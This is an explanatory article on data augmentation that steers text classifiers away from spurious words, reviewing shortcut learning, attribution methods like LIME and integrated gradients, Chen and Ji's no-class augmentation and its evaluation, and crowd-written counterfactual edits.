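# Data augmentation that teaches text models to rely on task-relevant words

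## How text classifiers come to rely on irrelevant words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews or toxic and harmless comments. Developers build one by collecting texts that people have labelled and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Usually nobody marks which words in each text justify the label, so a classifier can learn to get the right answer from irrelevant words. Its accuracy will still look fine as long as new texts resemble the ones it was trained on.

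Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. Engineers mostly use it to enlarge a small dataset. It can also change which words a classifier relies on, if the added examples break the correlation between a label and irrelevant words that happen to appear with it.

### From words to a loss

The review "My Kindle copy was boring" is labeled "negative". "Boring" is a task-relevant word because it helps determine the correct label, and replacing it with "gripping" would change that label to "positive". The word "Kindle" doesn't affect the correct label. But if Kindle owners wrote most of the negative reviews in the training data, "Kindle" would be an irrelevant cue, a word that is associated with a label in the training data but doesn't help determine the correct one. Researchers also call such cues shortcuts or spurious features.

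The classifier turns each word into numbers, combines them, and produces one score per class. In the simplest design every word has one weight for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the weights of the words present. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways but also end in one score per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

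p(c) = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score of k) over all classes k

With a score of 2 for negative and 0 for positive, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one text is −log p(correct label). Here the loss is about 0.13 if the correct label is negative and 2.13 if it is positive, so the loss is largest when the model gives a wrong label high probability.

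Gradient descent lowers the loss by making many small changes to the weights. In the simple additive classifier, one step on our review raises the "negative" weight of every word in it in proportion to 1 − p(negative) and lowers the "positive" weight of every word in proportion to p(positive). The update doesn't depend on whether a word is relevant, so the weights of "boring" and "Kindle" change by the same amount. These weights come to differ only through updates over the whole training set. A word's updates roughly cancel if it occurs equally often in both classes, and accumulate if it occurs mostly in one.

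*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a support vector machine trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", left over from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism". Training a support vector machine, like training other classifiers, favours any word that helps separate the classes, even an irrelevant one. The classifier labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly while using words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The held-out posts came from the same collection and also included headers, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem.

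A model can rely on an irrelevant cue even when a relevant feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a small artificial task in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example had one feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 noise features. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training data.

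Many settings of the weights classify all the training data correctly, and with this loss, gradient descent moves a linear model toward the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. This favours a shortcut feature with large values, because a small weight on it changes the score a lot. To classify the hundred or so examples where the shortcut points the wrong way, the model memorises their noise. Puli and colleagues' remedy keeps the data the same but changes the loss so that it rises again once scores pass a certain confidence.

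LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a small neural network. In their setup, the true label depends on two features jointly and on neither alone. Negation makes sentiment somewhat similar, since "good" and "not bad" are positive while "bad" and "not good" are negative. The data also contained a simple cue that nearly always matched the label. The network learned the cue first, exponentially fast, and the cue then hindered learning of the feature pair, even with roughly as much data as would have been enough without the cue. When the cue was less reliable, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the pair as well, without forgetting the cue.

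Whether a model relies on a feature depends on how easily it can pick the feature up, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity, and notes cases where networks relied on the less predictive of two features. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues report that sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, largely ignored the body of a film review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Ratings are relevant to sentiment, but a model that has relied on them may have learned little about reviews that lack them.

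### Word lists and four ways to edit

To edit the relevant words, a method first has to identify them, and many methods do this with a word list. WordNet (Miller, 1995) is a database that links English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to sets of synonyms, and links those sets by relations such as opposition. SentiWordNet gives each WordNet synonym set a positive, a negative and a neutral score, which sum to 1. Each sense of a word can therefore have different scores. *SENTIWORDNET 3.0* (Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2010) gives the example of "estimable", which in an earlier version scored 0.75 positive in the sense "deserving of respect" and fully neutral in the sense "may be computed".

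A program assigned these scores. It started with seven clearly positive and seven clearly negative terms, added more by following WordNet's links, and trained classifiers on the dictionary definitions. It then passed positivity and negativity from the words in each definition to the word being defined. The resulting rankings put roughly one pair in four in the wrong order when checked against about a thousand synonym sets that people had scored. Individual entries can also look odd. *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (Chen and Ji, 2019) lists "truly" as 0.625 positive and 0.375 neutral. It also gives 0.625 as the total positive score for "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" together, so "perfect" and "comfort" must have added nothing.

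The methods differ in which words they change and what they do with the label. The table shows each edit applied to "My Kindle copy was boring", which is labeled negative.

| Edit | Augmented example | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the relevant words | My Kindle copy was | no class |
| Replace relevant words with opposites | My Kindle copy was gripping | positive |
| Replace irrelevant words | My paperback copy was boring | negative |
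| Replace words with synonyms that make the current model err | My Kindle copy was dull | negative |

In the additive classifier, a label-flipping edit pushes the cue "Kindle" toward "positive" about as hard as the original text pushed it toward "negative", so the two pushes cancel, while those on "boring" and "gripping" remain. Replacing "Kindle" with "paperback" gives both words the same push, so the difference between them shrinks. Deletion works less directly. The stripped text pushes "Kindle" toward "no class", and it shifts the balance between "negative" and "positive" only once the classifier has begun to predict one of them from the remaining words. The adversarial edit starts from a text that the model already gets wrong, so the loss is large and the correction is too. The mistake need not involve a relevant word.

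Ordinary synonym augmentation looks similar but aims only at accuracy. It replaces words with synonyms whether or not they matter to the label, and keeps the label unchanged. *Lexical data augmentation for sentiment analysis* (Xiang, Chersoni and colleagues, 2021) compared three such methods on five sentiment datasets and found average gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4% for neural classifiers. Some of the replacements were clumsy, such as "beauty and the animal", but they did little harm as long as the label still held.

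Studies of the four edits in the table measure up to three outcomes. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on texts like the training data. Robustness is how well the model keeps that accuracy on edited texts or texts from another source. Interpretability is whether a person can see which words produced a prediction and make sense of them. Measuring interpretability requires an additional tool.

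### Two ways to score words

An attribution is a score for how much each word contributed to one prediction. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Ask the classifier for its probability on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that stay close to the original.
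4. Fit a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which words are present, using only a handful of words.

The linear model's weights are the attributions. Suppose a classifier gives the Kindle review a 0.9 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.6 without "boring", 0.7 without "Kindle" and 0.4 without either. The fitted model is then 0.4, plus 0.3 if "boring" is present, plus 0.2 if "Kindle" is present. The 0.2 weight shows that the classifier relies on "Kindle", a word irrelevant to sentiment.

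The weakness is in the removal step, which can reduce "The movie was bad" to "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier trained on natural sentences gives unreliable answers on such fragments, and uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, works from inside the network. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Taken only at the finished text, it can mislead, because the output may have levelled off. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the sole reason that the output is 1. So they start from a baseline with no signal, for text usually all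 zeros, and average the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. For input number i, with input x, baseline x′ and network F:

attribution(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) along the line from x′ to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and a word's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers that represent it. Computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line is usually enough. The method showed that the word "charles" triggered the answer type "yes/no" in a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for.

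Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of properties that any attribution should have. That argument is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, each proof that singles out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and it matters a good deal.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

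Chen and Ji show two classifiers that both correctly label a film review as positive. LIME ranks "a", "moving" and "can" as the top words for the first, and "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" for the second. Most readers would trust the second classifier more, but LIME's odd-looking explanation of the first is correct if that classifier does rely on "a" and "can".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right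 and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by learning this pattern, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its predictions.

Fidelity and plausibility are still confused. Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as gains in fidelity, but they scored explanations by agreement with words that human annotators had marked, and only on texts that the classifier labeled correctly. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this tests plausibility.

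Measuring faithfulness requires other tests. One is erasure, which involves deleting the top-scored words and checking whether the prediction changes, but this brings back the problem of broken text. Bastings and colleagues avoided that problem by controlling which words determined the label. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labeled the copies according to those tokens, and added them to the training data. The resulting models scored close to 100% on new texts with inserted tokens, while models trained without the copies scored 50%, so the resulting models must have been using the tokens. An attribution method should therefore rank those tokens first.

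On BERT, with a single planted token, the best LIME settings ranked that token first in 98 to 100% of cases across three datasets. When the label depended on two tokens together, LIME placed between 59 and 88% of them at the top. Integrated gradients did worse. On one sentiment dataset, it found the single token 29% of the time with an all-zero baseline and 71% with BERT's mask token as the baseline. The size of the gradient, a cruder measure, did best on BERT but poorly on most tests of an older type of network. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gaps are wide.

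On ordinary text, where nobody has planted anything, the methods can contradict one another. For one film review in the same study, "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients. Some of this disagreement comes from biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random strings of tokens with random labels, so that no word or position could matter. The attributions still favoured particular tokens and positions. Plain gradients favoured the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Using the same method to compare a classifier before and after augmentation removes only part of this bias, because the pattern also shifted between models and, by a smaller amount, between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

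## Tests of explanations: deleting sentiment words

To try to make sentiment classifiers' explanations make sense to a reader, Chen and Ji added no-class examples to the training data. These were reviews with the sentiment words deleted and an extra label, AUG, in place of "positive" or "negative". They chose the words to delete either by looking them up in SentiWordNet or by attacking the classifier with synonyms and taking the words that the attack replaced.

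### Removing the evidence from a text

Twelve years earlier, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had removed evidence from texts by hand in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them went through 1,800 film reviews and marked the passages that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, about eight per review. They then made "contrast" documents by deleting one marked passage at a time, and trained a support vector machine to be more confident about each original than about its contrast documents. For a positive review the rule was

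score(original) − score(contrast) ≥ μ

where μ is a margin that they tuned on held-out data. Training could break the rule at a cost. The score was a weighted sum of the words present, so every word that remains in the contrast document cancels out, and the weights of the deleted words must add up to at least μ. For "My Kindle copy was boring", with the sign reversed because the review is negative, the rule sets a minimum weight for "boring" and no condition on "Kindle".

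With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast documents raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking passages in only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. In a separate timing test, marking passages roughly doubled the time three of the four annotators needed and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) later reported that passages picked by a program helped as much as those picked by people.

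Chen and Ji's word-list method also needs no annotator:

1. Look up each word of a training review in SentiWordNet.
2. Delete the words that have a clear positive or negative score.
3. Give what remains the label AUG.
4. Train on the original and the stripped reviews together, with the usual cross-entropy loss over three classes.
5. At test time, ignore AUG and choose whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher score.

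AUG differs from a "neutral" class because a neutral review usually contains some sentiment words, such as "hell-bent" and "imaginable" in Chen and Ji's example, which the method would delete. They report that adding neutral reviews improved explanations only slightly, but give no figures. Crome, a later method for training reward models, similarly uses a "tie" label for pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways.

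Labeling a stripped review AUG assumes more than using it as a contrast document. Zaidan and colleagues required only that the classifier be less sure about the stripped review, whereas AUG means that the review belongs to neither class. That is often untrue. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews without the marked passages, it did worse than one trained on full reviews but better than one trained on the marked passages alone, so the remaining text still carried evidence about the class. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) reports the same pattern in clinical reports that doctors use to record where a cancer began. Classifiers trained on the remaining text did far better than those trained on the marked passages, which made up only about 4% of the text.

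### Finding the words with an attack

Many classification tasks lack the good word lists that exist for sentiment, so Chen and Ji's second method uses the classifier itself to find task-relevant words. It relies on an attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), in which the attacker can send texts to the classifier and see its probabilities but not its internal numbers.

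The basic operation replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar words close together. Alzantot and colleagues adjusted these vectors so that the neighbours would be synonyms, and dropped any neighbour beyond a fixed distance.
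3. Use a language model to rank the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Insert the candidate that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

A genetic algorithm then combines many such replacements. It starts with 60 copies of the review, each with one word replaced, and scores each copy by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. If the classifier mislabels the best copy, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps that copy and replaces the other 59 with new ones. To make a new copy, it draws two parents at random, favoring copies with higher scores, takes each word at random from either parent, and then replaces one more word. The attack fails if it has not changed the label after 20 rounds, or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words.

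On 1,000 IMDB film reviews that an LSTM classifier had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the basic operation without the genetic algorithm succeeded 52% of the time. The altered reviews mostly kept their meaning. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of them, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. In one example, changing "terrible" to "horrific" and making a few similar replacements switched the classifier's prediction from "negative" with 78% confidence to "positive" with 60% confidence.

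Chen and Ji ran this attack on their training reviews, deleted every word it had replaced, and called the shortened reviews AUG. They reasoned that if replacing certain words flips the prediction, those words must be critical to it. This is true of the replaced words as a group, but not of each one. In the "terrible" example, the attack also replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The algorithm is more likely to replace words that have many synonyms, and it doesn't restore words whose replacement made no difference.

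Alzantot and colleagues had tried adding 1,000 adversarial examples from the attack, with the correct labels, to the training data and retraining the classifier. The classifier learned those examples almost perfectly but was no harder to attack. FLAT, a later method from Chen and Ji, also trains on the synonyms instead of deleting the words.

### One sentence, two sets of deletions

A film review in Chen and Ji's paper begins "the only problem is that, by the end ...". The table shows what each method does to this text. It omits "by the end", which neither method changes.

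| Method | Words it picks out | Text with the label AUG |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "problem", "is", "no", "really" | the only that … one in the audience or the film seems to care |
| Attack | "problem" (became "difficulty"), "film" ("movie"), "care" ("caring") | the only is that … no one in the audience or the seems to really |

The two methods agree only on "problem". The word list misses "care" and removes "is", which carries no sentiment. The attack removes "care" but also "film". In another review, which praises an actor's "moving performance", the attack replaces "performance" and "films" but not "moving". The resulting example still contains a clearly positive word but is labeled as having no sentiment, so training on it pushes the model toward treating "moving" as neutral.

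Chen and Ji compare the methods by precision, the share of deleted words that express sentiment, and recall, the share of sentiment words that the method deletes. They judge that the word list has high precision, because a listed word is very likely to express sentiment, but low recall, because the list is incomplete. They judge that the attack has low precision. They based these judgements on examples and measured neither precision nor recall. The deletion of "is" is evidence against their judgement that the word list has high precision.

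The attack also takes much longer. Looking up words takes almost no time, while Alzantot and colleagues needed 43.5 seconds on average for each successful attack on a review of up to 100 words, and 5 seconds for sentences of about nine words. Chen and Ji added 4,885 examples from the attack to the training set of SST, a collection of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Generating them at those two speeds would take between 7 and 59 hours on one graphics card. Attacking the 22,500 longer reviews in their IMDB training set at the slower speed would take more than eleven days. The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text classifiers, describes the attack's language model as very slow and recommends a faster version.

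### Why a no-class example can help

A small calculation illustrates how a text labelled AUG can change the balance between "positive" and "negative", even though the classifier ignores AUG at test time. The calculation does not come from Chen and Ji's paper.

For a text labelled AUG, the loss is −log p(AUG). Its gradient on each class score is

- positive: p(positive)
- negative: p(negative)
- AUG: p(AUG) − 1

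Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the AUG score and lowers the positive and negative scores in proportion to their probabilities. If the classifier wrongly favours "positive" on a stripped review, the positive score falls more than the negative one, and the gap between them shrinks.

Suppose an irrelevant cue gives a stripped review a score of 1 for positive, 0 for negative and 0 for AUG. The probabilities are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. With a step size of 0.5, the positive score falls by 0.29 and the negative score by 0.11.

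| | Positive | Negative | AUG | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| After ten steps | −0.29 | −0.66 | 1.95 | 0.37 |

The effect fades as the classifier learns to predict AUG. By the tenth step, AUG has about 85% of the probability, which leaves little for the other two classes, so the step narrows the gap by less than 0.02. The calculation also changes the scores directly, whereas real training changes weights that affect the scores of many texts.

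Broken grammar may weaken the effect further, because a network can learn to recognise the fragments that deletion leaves by their grammar. Chen and Ji accept that deletion can turn "I like this movie" into "I this movie", and argue that such a fragment still helps the classifier to focus on the sentiment word in the original. But one of their networks processes runs of three to five words, which is enough to detect that "the only that" is odd. Once it gives fragments a high AUG score for this reason, the loss is small, so training does little to discourage use of the cue. Zaidan and colleagues had warned that ungrammatical sentences could cause trouble for classifiers that use more than single words, and suggested replacing the deleted words with a mask token instead.

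Training the simple additive classifier on the original review alongside the stripped one pushes "Kindle" toward both "negative" and AUG, but "boring" only toward "negative". "Boring" therefore becomes the word that separates "negative" from AUG. Because the classifier ignores AUG at test time, this alone does not change any answer.

### What Chen and Ji measured

They trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The training data came from three sets of film reviews: SST, with 6,920 sentences; MR, with 9,596 sentences; and IMDB, with 25,000 full-length reviews. They set aside a tenth of the MR and IMDB training data for tuning. They tested the attack method only on the CNN.

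The tests used LIME to explain each prediction, with 600 altered copies of each text, and took the highest-scoring words as keywords. They also used a method that passes each word through the network alone and picks the words whose internal representation is most similar to that of the whole text.

They then scored the explanations with a measure of their own, the coherence score. It adds up the SentiWordNet scores of the keywords to decide whether the explanation as a whole is positive, negative or neither. A test review counts as coherent in either of two cases:

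- the explanation is positive or negative, and matches the classifier's prediction;
- the explanation is neither, and the classifier's prediction is wrong.

The coherence score is the share of test reviews that count as coherent. Chen and Ji justify the second condition by saying that keywords without sentiment explain why the classifier went wrong. A review can thus count as coherent with an explanation such as "a, the, of", as long as the classifier's answer is wrong. With accuracy at 85%, at most 15% of the reviews can qualify this way. The first condition does not require the prediction to be correct.

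Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, then training with the word list and finally, for the CNN only, training with the attack.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Coherence, LIME | Coherence, similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, CNN | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.59 |
| SST, LSTM | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| MR, CNN | 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.66, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 |
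| MR, LSTM | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.60 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.23, 0.53, 0.47 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.78 |

Coherence rose in every comparison, and accuracy changed by at most 0.01. The gains with LIME were between 0.01 and 0.05, larger for the CNN than for the LSTM. The largest gain, from 0.23 to 0.53, came from the similarity method on IMDB, where the ordinary CNN had an unusually low score. The figures are reported without any spread across training runs, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance. Chen and Ji did not test whether the classifiers became more robust on edited reviews or on reviews from other sources.

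The comparison between the two methods is not quite even, because on SST the word list added only 1,624 training examples and the attack added three times as many. The word list still produced the larger gain in coherence.

Seven graduate students then rated LIME explanations for 100 test reviews from SST and MR. They saw, in random order, explanations from the ordinary CNN and from the CNN trained with the word list. They judged each explanation by the same two conditions but used their own reading of the keywords instead of SentiWordNet. The share of coherent explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.92 on SST and from 0.84 to 0.90 on MR. On the same reviews, the automatic score rose from 0.56 to 0.63 on SST and from 0.55 to 0.60 on MR.

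### How much of the gain is real

The problem is that SentiWordNet is used in both training and evaluation. The word-list method trains the classifier to respond to words that SentiWordNet scores as positive or negative, and the coherence score then checks whether the keywords are such words. The coherence score is therefore almost guaranteed to improve somewhat, even where the list is wrong.

SentiWordNet is wrong often enough to affect the scores. For a review calling a film an "impossibly dry account" of a painter's life, the ordinary CNN's keywords were "dry", "'re" and "sandwiched". SentiWordNet scored these as neutral, although most readers would take "dry" as a criticism. The word-list CNN's keywords were "unfortunately", "dry" and "account", which counted as negative. Much of the measured improvement in this case comes from how SentiWordNet treats "dry" and "unfortunately". Human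 scores were much higher than automatic scores for the same explanations (0.85 against 0.56 for the ordinary CNN on SST), which suggests that such misses are common.

Two results don't depend on using the SentiWordNet list twice. The attack method chooses its words without the list, and it raised LIME coherence by 0.02 or 0.03 on all three datasets. The human raters didn't use the list either, but they rated only the CNN trained with the word-list method, so no one has checked whether people see an improvement from the attack method or with the LSTM.

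The human gains are also small for the size of the test. If each score came from 100 independent reviews, a rough 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 0.16 for the SST gain and from −0.03 to 0.15 for the MR gain. The raters saw both explanations for each review, which could make the test more precise, depending on how the ratings changed. A gain of 7 in 100 would be convincing if 7 explanations had become coherent and none incoherent, but if 17 had become coherent and 10 incoherent, a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Chen and Ji do not report how many ratings changed in each direction. They also asked the raters which explanation in each pair was better but did not report the answers.

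LIME may account for part of the improvement. It deletes words, so its altered copies look much like no-class examples. After training on thousands of stripped reviews labelled AUG, a classifier gives lower positive and negative scores to any copy that lacks sentiment words, and LIME attributes the difference to the missing words. Chen and Ji fitted LIME to the score of the predicted class, although the prediction depends on the gap between the positive and negative scores. In the calculation above, ten steps lower the positive score by 1.29, and the negative score shares about half of that drop. The shared drop would make sentiment words look more important in LIME's explanation without changing any prediction.

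*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains that if a classifier never saw texts with missing words in training, its response to them depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. For example, LIME-like methods would explain a classifier trained only on single sentiment words by replacing the word with a mask token. The classifier's prediction for the mask token would then affect every explanation, although no training example had taught it what to predict. Ordinary CNNs have this problem, so LIME may have explained Chen and Ji's baseline poorly. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from better explanations, with little change in the classifier's behaviour.

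### Plausible words, unfaithful explanations

Both the coherence score and the human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. More recent studies have trained classifiers to favor sensible words and then measured faithfulness. Their training methods don't use no-class examples, but their results show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a second loss that penalised differences between the classifier's attributions and human annotations of which words mattered. The attributions, which estimate each word's contribution to the prediction, came from attention in the network's top layer, the weights used to combine information from different words. With the second loss, a score for how well these attributions ranked the annotated words above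 the rest rose from 35.6 to 78.6. When the attributions came instead from DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, the score for the same classifiers barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4.

The training changed the explanation but left the classifier's use of words largely the same. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. The network can keep using other words in its lower layers, which top-layer attention does not cover. When they tied the second loss to attention across all layers and forced that loss to be low, the DecompX score rose to 76.9. But the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon reviews, which the classifiers had not trained on. These scores are averages over 15 training runs.

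Chen and Ji's method has no explanation in its loss, so training cannot reduce the loss by changing only the explanation. A smaller risk of this kind remains because the no-class examples overlap with LIME's altered copies. Ferreira and colleagues' result also casts doubt on studies that check augmentation with attention alone. For example, *Extracting Problem and Method Sentence from Scientific Papers* (2026) reports that its augmentation method makes classifiers depend less on stock phrases in research papers. The evidence is that words such as "task", "framework" and "to" received less attention afterwards, but the classifier may still have used them.

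Results for hate-speech classifiers are more mixed. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one part of BERT's attention to match the words annotators had marked. They used two common tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those words are kept, and a smaller fall is better.

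| English test set | Ordinary BERT | Trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with human marks | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Overlap with the human marks quadrupled and sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness got slightly worse. In this comparison, only the sufficiency result supports the abstract's description of the explanations as more faithful.

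In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), Muscato, Chen and colleagues trained several such classifiers and ran the same tests on each. On the English data, a method that hides some of the human marks and trains the classifier to predict them had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.479, but an overlap of only 0.141. On the Portuguese data, the method from Eilertsen and colleagues scored best on both measures. The team also trained classifiers toward randomly sampled words. On the English data, this gave slightly more overlap than training toward the words that most annotators had marked (0.557 against 0.539), but on the Portuguese data it gave about half as much. The team used one fixed random seed, so some of these differences may be noise. Even so, a high overlap score is weak evidence that a classifier has learned people's reasons.

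Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rely on deleting words, so they share the problem of broken text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured sufficiency for human-marked words across six datasets and four language models. Replacing the other words with mask tokens instead of deleting them gave similar scores. They concluded that sufficiency mostly reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction. Training on the marked words improved classifiers on some tasks and models but not others, and a good sufficiency score did not predict an improvement.

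### Training on fragments without a new label

Training the classifier on texts with missing words, while keeping their original labels, can make deletion tests more reliable. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random. Their classifiers became much less sensitive to missing words, the scores of explanations changed drastically, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

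Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) used a similar method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on 16 classification datasets. In half of each training batch, they replaced a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with mask tokens. To test an explanation, they masked the words it ranked highest, recomputed the explanation, and repeated this until every word was masked. The explanation was faithful if accuracy fell faster than with random masking. After this training, explanations that work by masking words became consistently more faithful, and so did some that use gradients.

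The training texts look like Chen and Ji's, but their labels have a different effect. Keeping a text's original label trains the classifier to guess as well as it can from the remaining words, including any irrelevant cues among them. The AUG label trains it to treat those words as evidence for neither class. Keeping the original label therefore makes explanations more accurate but does not discourage the use of "Kindle". The AUG label may discourage it, but can distort LIME's explanations. Madsen and colleagues and Hase and colleagues removed words at random, so they did not test what happens when the missing words are always the sentiment words.

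Other recent work builds the same idea into language models from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in masked words throughout its training. Because the model has learned to handle missing words, explanations that remove words do not give it unfamiliar input. It scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) more directly rewards a language model for naming the factors that changed its decision and leaving out those that did not. The correct explanation depends on how that model behaves, so it has to be worked out again as training changes the model and cannot come from a fixed resource such as SentiWordNet.

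A test without LIME could show more directly whether no-class examples change which words a classifier uses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes suitable sentence pairs, which were made to check whether a test of explanations can detect faithfulness. Each pair consists of an SST sentence containing exactly one word from a sentiment list and the same sentence with that word deleted. Deleting a positive word should lower the positive score relative to the negative one. A second set adds "it was" and a sentiment word to sentences that had no sentiment word, which keeps them grammatical. Running Chen and Ji's classifiers on both sets, and on pairs that differ only in an irrelevant word, would show whether training with AUG made the gap between the positive and negative scores depend more on sentiment words and less on other words.

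## Tests on edited texts: swapping key words and flipping the label

If a classifier relies on "boring" rather than "Kindle", its answer should change when "boring" becomes "gripping". Researchers can check this without an attribution method. They edit the test texts so that the correct label flips, then compare the classifier's accuracy on the unedited texts (original accuracy) with its accuracy on the edited texts, measured against the new labels (edited accuracy).

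With two classes, a classifier that uses only the unedited words gives both versions of a text the same answer. Because the edit flips the label, that answer is right for one version and wrong for the other, so the classifier's accuracies on the original and edited texts add up to 100%. If it scored 80% on the originals, it would score 20% on the edited texts. A classifier that scores 80% on the originals and 50% on the edited texts must therefore make some use of the edited words.

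### Edits by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB film reviews. The workers were told to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. Two workers edited each review. The researchers read every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and dropped 60 reviews that had no good enough revision. They paired each remaining review with one of its revisions, chosen at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

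A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The whole study, which included a second dataset, cost $10,778.14.

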